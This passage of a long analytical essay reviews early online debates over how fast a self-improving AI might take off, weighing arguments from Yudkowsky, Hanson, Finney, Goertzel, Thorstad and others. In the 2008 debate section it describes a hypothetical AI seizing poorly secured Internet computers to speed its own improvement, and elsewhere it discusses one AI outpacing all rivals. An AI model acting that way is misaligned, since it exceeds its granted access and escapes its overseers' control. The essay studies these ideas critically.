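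Yudkowsky's middle ground would be empty only if an AI that fell short of a takeoff were nearly useless, one that passed the threshold improved very quickly, and neither programmers nor the chip industry could gradually turn the first kind of AI into the second.

None of these conditions follows from recursive self-improvement. In the simple sum from Yudkowsky's 1998 theory, an AI whose gains shrink by a tenth each round still achieves a total gain ten times its first, which could be worth a lot of money. An AI above the threshold could also take a year over each cycle. The third condition is the hardest to defend, because Yudkowsky's own plans violated it. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed selling an early AI as a programming tool and building an industry around it. In 1998 he had also expected "a long period while we add more computers" and adjust the code.

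An AI that helps its developers but can't replace them is the clearest counterexample. Suppose it does a share f of the development work almost instantly, and humans do the rest at their usual speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. If the share rises steadily from 0% to 100% over ten years, the project makes 6.9 years' worth of ordinary progress in the first five years, 23 years' worth in the first nine, and another 23 years' worth in the eleven months after that. Such a takeoff is gradual for most of the decade and very fast at the end, so people have both warning and a reason to hurry.

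Yudkowsky was talking about a finished seed AI, which by design would need less help than this, and he had qualified his claim with "probably". But when Samantha Atkins complained that the fast path assumed a lot of "friggin magic", he unfairly described the slow path as one where people achieve human-equivalent AI and it "hangs around in the same place for the next fifty years". In Kurzweil's account, the machines improve every year, and so do the people who use them.

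Yudkowsky made a more careful version of the argument in *Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 post. He accepted that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, but thought a soft one would require an exactly right law of diminishing returns, which made it a narrow "keyhole". A commenter asked why he didn't just say that he didn't know what would happen. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that one can estimate how narrow the keyhole is without predicting the exact course of a takeoff. But in the equation dc/dt = k·c^p, with k = 1, the keyhole is wide, because any exponent between 1/2 and 3/2 gives a thousandfold increase in c that takes between two and 61 years. It becomes narrow only if k is large, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of k. Bostrom later called the middle ground a "moderate takeoff", which lasts months or years according to *Superintelligence 6*.

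### Five differences

| | Gradual singularity (Kurzweil) | Hard takeoff (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Locality** | Spread across the economy, and partly inside people's brains | Inside one project until the last stage |
| **Warning time** | Decades | Possibly none outside the project |
| **Number of actors** | Tens of thousands of projects, with rivals close together | One AI that leaves every rival behind |
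| **Hardware trends** | Drive the change and set its dates | Provide a stock of computers for the AI to use |
| **Useful preparation** | Regulate each technology as it arrives | Get the first AI's goals right before it runs |

These differences don't always occur together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that one actor could come to dominate even if the takeoff lasts for years. Faster progress makes any lead more valuable. If technology advances ten times faster than usual, a group six months ahead has what would normally be a five-year lead. Kurzweil's three speech recognition firms stayed close together, but technology was advancing at an ordinary pace then.

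A slowdown in chip improvement would be evidence of a later singularity on Kurzweil's account, because it would delay his singularity directly. It would matter much less to a hard takeoff if the world already had enough computers, although it could still delay the research that produces the first AI.

Kurzweil advised letting technology advance but giving up a few dangerous parts of it. For example, he supported a guideline against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He took some comfort from the way people had contained computer viruses by responding to each new one. This approach works only if people survive the first failure and have time to respond. Brown was unsure whether the singularity would be gradual or fast, and he thought nobody could choose which, since that depended on how hard intelligence was to understand. He hoped to join the researchers or help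 fund them in case it was fast.

Samantha Atkins wanted people to try for a gradual singularity, because she thought gradual augmentation might be the only way for humans to become more than human without massive destruction and terror. Yudkowsky replied that deliberate slowness would not remove the danger, because even if every friendly AI agreed to hold back, somebody would eventually build an AI that refused. This is a serious problem if a hard takeoff is possible. If it isn't, such an AI would gain only a little before others could respond, and the case for going slowly is much better.

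Brian Atkins, by then a director of the Singularity Institute, objected to waiting. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and a ten-year delay would multiply that. The total is roughly 550 million deaths, on the generous assumption that a singularity would have prevented all of them. But counting only the roughly six billion people alive at the time, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about nine percentage points.

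## What objections to fast self-improvement did members raise, and how were they answered?

Some members argued that self-improvement would stall, because an AI would run out of improvements or because no mind can design one better than itself. If they were right, there would be no takeoff. Others thought self-improvement would continue, but that each step would take so long that a takeoff would last years or decades. The objectors rarely made clear which objection they were making.

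### Hanson asks what the estimate is based on

Hanson thought timing was the central issue. In September 1998 he told the Extropians list that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might create superhuman machines, and a world we can hardly imagine, over the next billion years. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that. Hanson wanted an analysis that justified such a short timescale, and he thought Vinge had offered only his comparison between human thought and natural selection.

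Hanson took the comparison to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking do, and he didn't think history supported this. Economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although the human brain ran no faster, and it had hardly sped up in response to the past century's great gains in computer speed. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to affect growth, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, even an economy dominated by computers might double only every two years. That would be revolutionary by economic standards, but the economy would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

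He also criticized the halving series, in which faster computers design still faster ones. By that logic, doubling the number of people who design computers should halve the time to the next doubling in speed, and he didn't think anyone expected that. Yudkowsky agreed that the series was not plausible and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman technological ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Much of that range is too slow to count as a hard takeoff in the usual sense.

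Ten days earlier, Hanson had asked Yudkowsky what such estimates were based on, if not analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. He warned that it would be a very weak argument to say that one estimate is as good as another because superintelligence is like nothing anyone has known. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He thought analogies would mislead because nature contains no minds that improve themselves. Evolution is one process that improved another, the human brain, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

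Two days later Yudkowsky put the difference into an equation. If y is the AI's level of progress, then y′ = P(y), meaning that the rate of improvement depends on the AI's own current level and not on evolution or outside technology. He used the equation only to show why other people's analogies failed, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. He based his forecast on how he thought his own design would behave. It would get stuck on designing its own architecture, break through, reach human intelligence, and then improve suddenly. He said he began to guess at that last step, and he ended the forecast soon after it, reasoning that everyone else's projections used flawed assumptions and that his own were probably flawed too.

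History is arguably a poor guide to something without precedent, but that only removes a reason to expect slow growth. To expect fast growth, Hanson would have had to trust a mental simulation of a program that nobody had written.

Yudkowsky still cited history when it supported his case. Besides the Cro-Magnons, he pointed to writing and the printing press, which he thought had each sharply shortened the time scale of progress. Hanson replied that these were jumps in the rate of growth, not in the level reached. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Even if an economy's growth rate jumps overnight from 1% to 10% a year, it still needs 73 years to grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made people smarter, and that smarter people had then sped up culture and population growth, but that these changes had not made people smarter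 in turn. This explains why the rise of the Cro-Magnons did not lead to runaway growth, but it also means that they were not an example of what he was predicting.

The exchange ended without a resolution. Hanson told the list the next day that he should probably stop responding to Yudkowsky, because he wanted members to examine Vinge's argument instead of their own. (The two men took the subject up again, at much greater length, in 2008.)

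### Big insights and small ones

Hanson also argued that people make the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as people get better at improving things. He thought that large, easy improvements were very rare, and that most growth came from accumulating small ones made across a whole economy. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long stream of large, easy improvements in its own design when nobody had found one anywhere else.

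Yudkowsky thought AI research had advanced through a handful of big insights. Hanson replied that, if so, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he concluded that the skill consists of many little insights that take years to learn.

Yudkowsky answered the challenge by writing the page, with about one sentence on each of five successes. He described the insight behind neural networks as capturing a pattern with many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that general relativity also fits into two sentences, although understanding them takes years. He considered the theory one big insight into a very complex structure that contains both small and large insights.

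The comparison with relativity is a fair answer to the idea that a big insight must be quick to learn. But it also supports much of Hanson's argument. If people need years of study before they can use a one-sentence insight, much of their ability comes from that study, and an AI would have to acquire the equivalent somehow.

Hanson also pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO, another of the five. Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big insights and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge, as he was doing with Cyc. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky replied, noting that Cyc had achieved none of its major goals. Cyc's failure shows that it is hard to build a mind by typing in facts, but not that a mind can do without them. The language models of the 2020s rest on a fairly short list of ideas, which favors Yudkowsky's view, but they also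 depend on an enormous number of small regularities learned from text, as Hanson's view would suggest.

Even if Hanson was right that progress comes in small steps, it could still be fast. John Clark, another member, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would need to hear why the rate should rise that much. His objection makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule out a takeoff, whose length would depend on how quickly an AI could work through the small steps.

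### A program that stalled after three rounds

Most of these arguments had no experiments behind them, but Finney (1999) described one experiment to the Extropians list in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*. For his PhD in 1984, Perry had tried to write a program that would increase its own intelligence exponentially and so change the world.

Perry started with two copies of the same program, which Finney called the doctor and the patient. The doctor altered the patient and then tested it on a problem such as the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It scored the patient on how good its answer was after a fixed time, and used the scores to decide what to alter next. After a while Perry replaced the doctor with a copy of the improved patient. The new doctor should have been better at improving patients, so the gains should have grown from round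 to round. But the new doctor found a few more improvements, and after two or three rounds there were none.

Finney did not conclude that self-improvement was impossible, since Perry had deliberately made the program quite stupid. But he thought the way it failed was instructive. It had reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. People can easily see when a simple program is stuck this way, but they would find it much harder to see that they, or a mind smarter than theirs, were stuck too.

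Finney also proposed a measure he called intelligence gain, which is how much smarter a change makes the program divided by how much more complicated it makes it. A program that becomes 50% smarter and 25% more complicated has a gain of 2, and the next improvement should be easier. A program that becomes 10% smarter and 20% more complicated has a gain of 0.5, and it understands itself less well after every such improvement. Yudkowsky's 1998 theory had a similar threshold, but Finney gave a reason why an AI might drop below it. He saw no guarantee that the gain would stay above 1 from a simple program to a superintelligence, and a single stretch below 1 could stop the AI's improvement or make it extremely slow.

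Yudkowsky thought Finney's explanations were far too general for what was probably a simple program. The program's limited set of heuristics could make only a limited set of improvements. More speed would only have given the same results sooner, whereas a faster Deep Blue played a qualitatively better game. He also thought the part doing the improving was too similar to the part being improved, and that both were too simple. In his own design, the whole mind would work on one specialized module at a time.

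When the discussion returned to local optima two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that a system that could not notice it was stuck and think its way out probably lacked the abilities needed to understand its own design.

His account of Perry's program is plausible. But his answer about local optima comes close to defining a real seed AI as one that doesn't get stuck, and it gives no reason to think that people could write such a program. Noticing that you are stuck is also easier than getting unstuck. Mathematicians usually know when they have made no progress on a problem for ten years, but knowing it doesn't give them the proof.

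Finney questioned whether takeoff would happen at all, and the evidence at the time supported that doubt. Perry's program and EURISKO were both attempts at self-improving software, and both had run out of improvements.

### Can a mind improve what it doesn't fully understand?

In the same thread, Joseph Sterlynne asked whether a mind of human ability could understand all of itself, which it might need to do to upgrade itself. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't need to, because it could examine and change one part at a time.

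Leitl argued on SL4 in February 2002 that everyone has a ceiling on the complexity of the systems they can build, that his own was quite low, and that a team's is not much higher. He predicted that programmers who tried to write an AI explicitly would fail, and he favored evolutionary methods. Samantha Atkins answered that people can build systems above their ceiling by dividing them into subsystems, as long as each subsystem stays below it and so does the way they all interact.

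Dividing a system into parts helps only if most of the parts don't affect one another. This is hard to achieve because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Engineers can design a program with mostly independent parts, but a mind shaped by evolution or learning may not divide as neatly.

Atkins didn't think people were good at this kind of work either, since even expert programmers had only rules of thumb for improving software toward a goal. But she thought most software could be made about ten times better without much specialized knowledge, and that programmers usually left it alone for fear of breaking it. If the same were true of a seed AI's code, the AI could make one quick tenfold improvement. That would be a good start, but it would not show that a second was available.

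Goertzel said he would keep self-modification manageable by having Novamente at first rewrite only the routines that controlled its thinking, not its main C++ program. These routines would be written in a simpler language designed for the purpose. They would run about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++ at first, and perhaps ten times slower in the next version. Leitl objected that an AI trying to bootstrap itself needs more computing power, not less. Atkins sided with Goertzel, because a separate, automatic step could later translate the routines into fast code. She was probably right about the programming, but Leitl had identified a real drawback, since making an AI's code easier for it to understand may also make the code slower.

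Finney had also objected in 1998 that an AI that changes itself has to know whether the change was an improvement. It could start with IQ tests, but it would soon outgrow them, and then each generation would have to write a test for one smarter than itself. Yudkowsky again appealed to modules. The AI would not have to judge a whole mind, only whether a module was faster, searched deeper, or (for a chess module) could beat Deep Blue. This answer works well for chess but less well for a module that decides which problems are worth studying, since nobody has a quick test for that.

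In *Is there a model for RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Matt Mahoney (2008) argued on SL4 that no agent could dependably build one smarter than itself, or even recognize one by testing it. This is too strong, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but finding those factors takes longer. A weak chess player can tell which of two grandmasters won a game.

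Mahoney had a better point when he asked for a working model, a simulated world, however simple, in which agents made themselves more intelligent without a test supplied from outside. If nobody could build one, he asked, why should anyone believe that humans were about to do it in reality? This was a reasonable question nearly a quarter of a century after Perry's experiment. The game-playing programs of the following decade, which became superhuman by playing against themselves, would not have satisfied him, since the rules of the game supplied an outside test by determining who won.

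He also listed arguments in favor of self-improvement, including that the genetic information for the brain comes to only about ten million bits, the size of a long novel, while an adult brain learns about a billion bits. He concluded that people have enough mental capacity to understand their own code. But a short text can be hard to understand. Biologists have had nearly the whole human genome since 2003, and they still can't tell from it how a brain works.

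### Limits from the theory of computation

Mahoney's most technical objection was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If intelligence requires this complexity, then self-improvement can't start.

Peter de Blanc found a mistake in the premise. His counterexample was a machine that makes copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. Only finitely many machines fall below any given level of complexity, so the endless series of copies must eventually rise above it. Thomas McCabe (2008) accepted this but thought it was beside the point. A related theorem does hold, which says that an output's complexity can exceed the combined complexity of the program and its input only by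 a small constant. But a billion PCs can do far more than one while being barely more complex, because a short description covers them all.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Complexity and Intelligence*. The fastest way to raise the complexity of a living thing is to make millions of random changes to it, since only random information can't be compressed, but nobody would call those changes an improvement.

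Algorithmic complexity also ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is very short, but it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. People mostly want a more intelligent machine to give good answers in a reasonable time, and the theorem doesn't limit that. Mahoney's objection therefore doesn't show that takeoff is impossible or that it must be slow.

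Finney's 1998 objection about search was harder to dismiss. He suggested that intelligence might just be a matter of searching through possible solutions, and that brains might already be moderately good at it. If a planner considers ten options at each step, looking one step further takes ten times as much computing power, so a machine a thousand times more powerful can plan only three steps further ahead. An AI might surpass human genius and then lack the computing power for further gains.

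Yudkowsky replied that quantum computers should, in theory, be able to handle such exponential searches. This was too optimistic. The general quantum search method that Lov Grover published in 1996 reduces the number of search steps to about its square root, so a planner could look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Beyond that, the computation needed would still grow exponentially with how far ahead the planner looked.

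A better reply is that much of intelligence consists of not having to search. Good chess players consider far fewer moves than a simple program does because they know which ones to ignore, and a self-improving AI could get better at this without faster hardware. It also may not need to see very far ahead, since whoever sees three steps further than everyone else in a contest may win nearly every time. But Finney had allowed for more efficient search, and he was asking how much more efficient it could become.

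In the February 2002 discussion on SL4, Goertzel had mentioned that different kinds of self-modification could be described mathematically. Christian Szegedy (2002), then at the University of Bonn and later a prominent deep learning researcher, doubted it. He pointed out that nearly all reasonably complex systems can compute the same things, so the only question is how efficiently they do it. To show that one system is less efficient than another, you have to prove that it can't do some task in fewer than a certain number of steps, and such proofs are almost impossible for most systems and most tasks. Szegedy was writing about Goertzel's categories, but the same difficulty prevented anyone from proving that an AI would soon reach a ceiling. The lack of such a proof didn't show that an AI had room to improve, either. Yampolskiy's (2015) survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity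 via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, was still analyzing how the limits on computation might restrict recursive self-improvement.

A fixed amount of hardware sets a more obvious limit. In August 1999 Jeff Davis told the Extropians list that the smallest machine able to run the first version of an AI would also be the largest machine available to its optimized descendants. He accepted that the jump from a wasteful program to an optimal one might be large, but asked how it could be unbounded. He thought researchers could control an AI by learning how large a jump to expect from each program and machine. Yudkowsky guessed that the first seed AI would be so inefficient that its hardware would easily be enough for an intelligence beyond the human level, but he didn't know whether it would be enough for superintelligence. He didn't claim an unbounded jump, so Davis's point still stands that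 hardware would limit how far the AI could get before it needed more computers. Yudkowsky was more critical of the plan to experiment, because he expected the last seed AIs to be too expensive to run repeatedly.

### Learning from people

Goertzel thought an AI would have to learn much of what it needed from people, which would take time. He argued this in June 2002 while debating Novamente with Yudkowsky, in an SL4 discussion that began as "How hard a Singularity?". People learn many patterns of thought from one another that nobody can fully explain, and he expected an AI to learn these the same way. He wrote that learning to program would be much slower without other people's code and help, because each programmer would have to invent every technique alone.

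Yudkowsky was not sure that people learn patterns of thought from each other at all. He wrote that code is easy to experiment with and doesn't refer to an outside world the AI has never seen, and that the AI can use its own solutions instead of having to find the human one.

Members disagreed about what an AI can discover for itself. Yudkowsky was right that a program gets quick and reliable feedback on whether its code runs. But code that runs may still be badly designed, and programmers often learn this only after maintaining it for years, or from a colleague who has.

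Goertzel's argument supported his estimate, made the year before, that a takeoff would last years rather than hours. But people can teach an AI only up to about the human level, so their slowness would mainly delay its reaching that level. It would slow the takeoff itself only if the AI still had a lot to learn about programming minds when it reached human level overall. Goertzel expected this, because he thought an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own code.

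An AI could also learn in parallel. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 hours of work with people. One AI on an ordinary working schedule would need about five years, but a thousand copies that pooled what they learned would need ten hours, if a thousand people were willing to teach them. Much of what people know is also available in writing, which an AI can read without waiting for anyone. Goertzel's objection is strongest for skills that few people have and nobody has written down.

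### Software, factories and experiments

In January 2002 Samantha Atkins wrote on the Extropians list that software was "the nearest to flat" of all the trends the group cared about. Hardware was improving exponentially, while programming tools hardly improved at all. She expected software to be the most important technical bottleneck on the way to the singularity.

Leitl replied that hardware could not be taken for granted either. He was thinking of adaptive machines that would manufacture things on every scale. Such a machine would have to monitor its work and correct errors within about 20 milliseconds, without ever losing track, because a mistake could wreck the whole factory. He valued a single load of wafers in a chip factory at $20 million.

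By Leitl's figures, a processor that carries out two billion operations a second gets through 40 million in 20 milliseconds. That is 20 operations for each of the two million pixels from a pair of cameras, which is very little for making sense of a scene. He wanted to evolve the control program instead of writing it, and thought this could reduce the number by another factor of a hundred, to one operation for every five pixels.

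This was a good answer about factories in 2002, but it left Atkins's bottleneck in place and added a second, temporary one. Six years later, the $199 graphics card from the check on Eder's forecast could carry out about 10,000 operations per pixel in the same time.

A software bottleneck would mainly delay the arrival of AI. Its effect on the speed of takeoff depends on why software had improved so slowly. If the reason was that good programmers were scarce and slow, an AI that could program would remove the bottleneck, and takeoff could be fast. But if large programs are inherently hard to get right, as Leitl's argument about ceilings suggests, the AI would have the same trouble with its own code. Atkins didn't say which explanation she believed.

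Other objections, including Bradbury's about heat and power, concerned the physical world. According to *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, AI developer Peter Voss objected that agents learn by doing experiments, looking at the results and designing new ones, which takes time if the experiments happen in the real world. The essay replies that an AI can practice some skills, such as playing go, entirely inside a computer and do other experiments in virtual worlds, and that experiments in molecular nanotechnology could be extremely fast.

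A simulation is useful only as far as its makers understand what they are simulating. Go is easy to simulate perfectly because people invented the rules, but nobody has comparable rules for how a new drug will affect a patient over ten years. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its experiments need only computers, but a large one can occupy many machines for months. Voss's point therefore concerns how long takeoff lasts, and it matters less for an AI improving its own code than for one trying to cure diseases or build factories.

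### Thorstad and the supply of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the most developed version of Hanson's point about easy improvements more than twenty years later, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He was willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence, but objected to the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argued that its defenders had shown at most that such growth was possible.

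Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because companies vastly increased research labor and spending, while research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argued that AI researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. Even a small decline would compound into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

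The last step leaves something out. When an AI improves itself, it also becomes a better researcher, so the research effort compounds too. What matters is which of the two changes faster. Let c be the AI's capability, and suppose that research productivity falls in proportion to c^b while the research effort grows in proportion to c. The growth rate of c is then proportional to c/c^b, which gives

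dc/dt = k·c^(2 − b)

This is the equation dc/dt = k·c^p from the discussion of takeoff speed, with p = 2 − b. Growth accelerates if b is below 1, meaning that research productivity falls by less than half each time capability doubles. Growth is exponential if b equals 1 and slows down if b is above 1.

Thorstad's figures for chips imply that b is roughly 0.2, far below 1, if chip capacity doubled every two years. Capacity would then have doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while productivity fell eighteenfold, or about 4.2 halvings. Each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Over ten doublings, productivity would fall nearly fourfold, while a self-improving AI's research effort would rise about a thousandfold. So his example of diminishing returns is compatible with accelerating growth.

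Thorstad has good replies to this. Chip research also needs factories and materials, which don't double when the number of researchers does. The decline may get steeper near physical limits, and he cites many forecasters who expected chip progress to end within the decade. He also thinks a single bottleneck could limit overall progress. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. (An AI might find an algorithm that avoids the slow steps, but one may not exist.) And b could be much higher for the software of a mind than for chips.

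He also warns against assuming that acceleration will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population that went to infinity in 2026. The curve fitted past data well, but population growth slowed, and the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

That example shows that accelerating growth can end long before infinity, and nobody on the lists had a strong argument that an AI's growth would continue for any particular length of time. But a takeoff could matter even if it were brief. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that exceeds people as far as people exceed mice than against one that becomes ten times as capable as its makers within a few months.

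## What did the early advocates later withdraw, and what did they keep?

Yudkowsky dropped his early dates for the singularity within a few years and more gradually abandoned his plan to build a seed AI, but he never stopped expecting a fast takeoff. Goertzel kept trying to build a thinking machine and changed little in his views except the predicted date.

### "A different person"

Yudkowsky later posted a notice telling readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said he had been online since he was young and did not share that person's opinions. The notice covers most of the documents that made the group known, including *The Plan to Singularity*, *Creating Friendly AI* and the forecast of October 2001.

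Yudkowsky's disavowal of his early work is a poor guide to what he had changed his mind about, because it lists no mistakes. In January 2002, just after the cut-off, he was still giving 2005 to 2020 as his range. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, describes a disavowal of everything before 2003, which would include that message. Yudkowsky also kept several ideas from the disavowed years, including the takeoff of a couple of weeks and the nanotechnology by courier.

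He was more specific about the range, which he had made by stretching his "real guess" of 2008 to 2015 at both ends. But later dates seemed unlikely to him mainly because he believed that guess. Stretching the range evenly wouldn't have helped much, since a range centred on the same guess would have had to begin in about 1996 to reach 2026. He needed a long tail on the late side to allow for the possibility that his theory of AI was wrong.

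In autumn 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of autobiographical posts about his early mistakes. He recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what was right and do it, so the important thing was to build one quickly. According to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the posts mainly explain why he took so long to become very worried about AI with the wrong goals. He mainly faulted his old plans for ignoring how hard and how important it is to get those goals right. Garfinkel found no reckoning in the posts with the failed forecasts or with how highly Yudkowsky had rated his own technical ideas.

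This change of mind undermined his plan to win the race against nanotechnology. Hurrying made much less sense once he thought a superintelligence would probably be dangerous unless somebody had first solved a very hard problem.

Yudkowsky at first kept the idea of building the AI himself. He wrote in his guide for seed AI programmers that the Institute would use a successor to the theory in *Levels of Organization*, which might let the project need fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. In 2011 he still hoped to assemble a team. By 2022 he was publicly saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and he later campaigned to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

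### Why he stopped giving dates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked a family of AI forecasts, including one very like those his friends had relied on. He imagined himself arguing with Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated that a brain carries out about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match this by 2010, so he expected strong AI at around that time. His hardware forecast was if anything too cautious, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but strong AI did not follow.

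Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge

Only the first appears on a graph, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the present minimum.

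He thought people could safely predict that AI would arrive eventually, but could almost never predict when a new invention would arrive until it was about two years away, and often not even then. By that standard, nobody should have taken his own 2001 forecast seriously, since it put the most likely arrival seven to nine years ahead. In the dialogue he mentions "my own personal inability to make predictions like that" and adds that he may just be bad at it.

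In the same essay he kept his 2001 argument about slow neurons, but concluded only that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. This claim is much safer than the earlier one because it doesn't specify how many fewer, or when anyone will be that skilled.

Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, which gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. In *Biological Anchors*, the writer Scott Alexander notes that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner but gave few numbers, except for a not entirely serious offer of even odds on 2030. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up better than her critics' did, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky was probably right that her date was too late, but he doesn't deserve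 much credit for timing because he had mostly declined to give a date himself.

### The 2008 debate

By 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson were both writing for the blog Overcoming Bias, and late that year they returned there to the argument they had left unfinished ten years earlier. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. ("Foom" is meant to be the sound of an AI suddenly becoming superintelligent.)

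Yudkowsky expected a jump in ability inside a single project over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". This was essentially the estimate he had given Charles Hixson in 2001, but by 2008 he had more arguments for it. He argued that a soft takeoff would need returns to fall within a narrow "keyhole", and he also offered several sources of sudden progress that don't require an AI to rewrite itself. He defended a fast takeoff again in 2021, against Paul Christiano.

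In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly secured computers on the Internet or rents a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky allowed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make an AI only ten times as fast at making improvements, which would cut the fifty years to five. If the AI's speed rose in proportion to its hardware, the changes would take less than two days. He expected the gains to compound from there, because each later improvement would apply to far more computing power. But nobody had measured how much extra hardware would speed up improvement, so the first step could take days or years.

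He also thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees might be a precedent. Their brains have much the same anatomy, so perhaps a few last changes to a mind can make it far more powerful. He called this only a light suggestion, since five million years is enough time for a great many changes.

He was most willing to predict a jump at the point when the AI could do AI theory, which would require being able to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, not just edit its own code. He expected this ability at around the human level. In 2001 he had thought a takeoff would probably start well before that, so he had moved the most dramatic part somewhat later, though he still allowed for an earlier start. One reader pointed out that people might get years or decades of warning if nothing dramatic happens until an AI can rewrite the textbook. That seems right if the AI acquires its other skills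 one at a time, in public.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve those same tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools often help improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

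Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at improving computers. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the century's most important tools long before nearly everyone else, and had a skilled team working on this kind of feedback, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

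Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A mouse helps an engineer, but the engineer who designs the next mouse has the same brain as before. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the appearance of human brains, after which one species did take over. This is his old distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, and it reasonably answers the Engelbart example. But it leaves Hanson's question to the investor open, because a difference in kind doesn't establish how large or quick the returns will be.

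Hanson also listed conditions that shrink the best competitor's lead over the rest: information leaks, competitors share standards, or they depend on one another for supplies. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because people could copy them. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added differences in values, which he thought would make AI projects less willing to share their work than Engelbart had been to share the mouse with other scientists. This part of the debate is about whether one project would pull ahead of the others, and Hanson could be right about that even if takeoff were very fast.

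When Hanson raised the idea of output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" of work to bring the AI to a critical point first. His estimate of weeks or hours therefore started from that point, and he did not say how capable the AI would be by then.

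### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the disagreement in economic terms. An AI can spend its thinking on faster hardware, larger systems or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. The question is how much it gets back. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compared it to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. (This k plays the same role as g in the simple sum for his 1998 theory. It is not the constant k in the equation for capability growth.)

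| Return | Argument for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1: "intelligence fizzle" | Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, and the easy discoveries run out | A million artificial geniuses achieve little more than one |
| k slightly above 1: "intelligence combustion" | A world full of clever people has grown roughly exponentially for decades | Economic growth speeds up gradually, and no single AI matters much |
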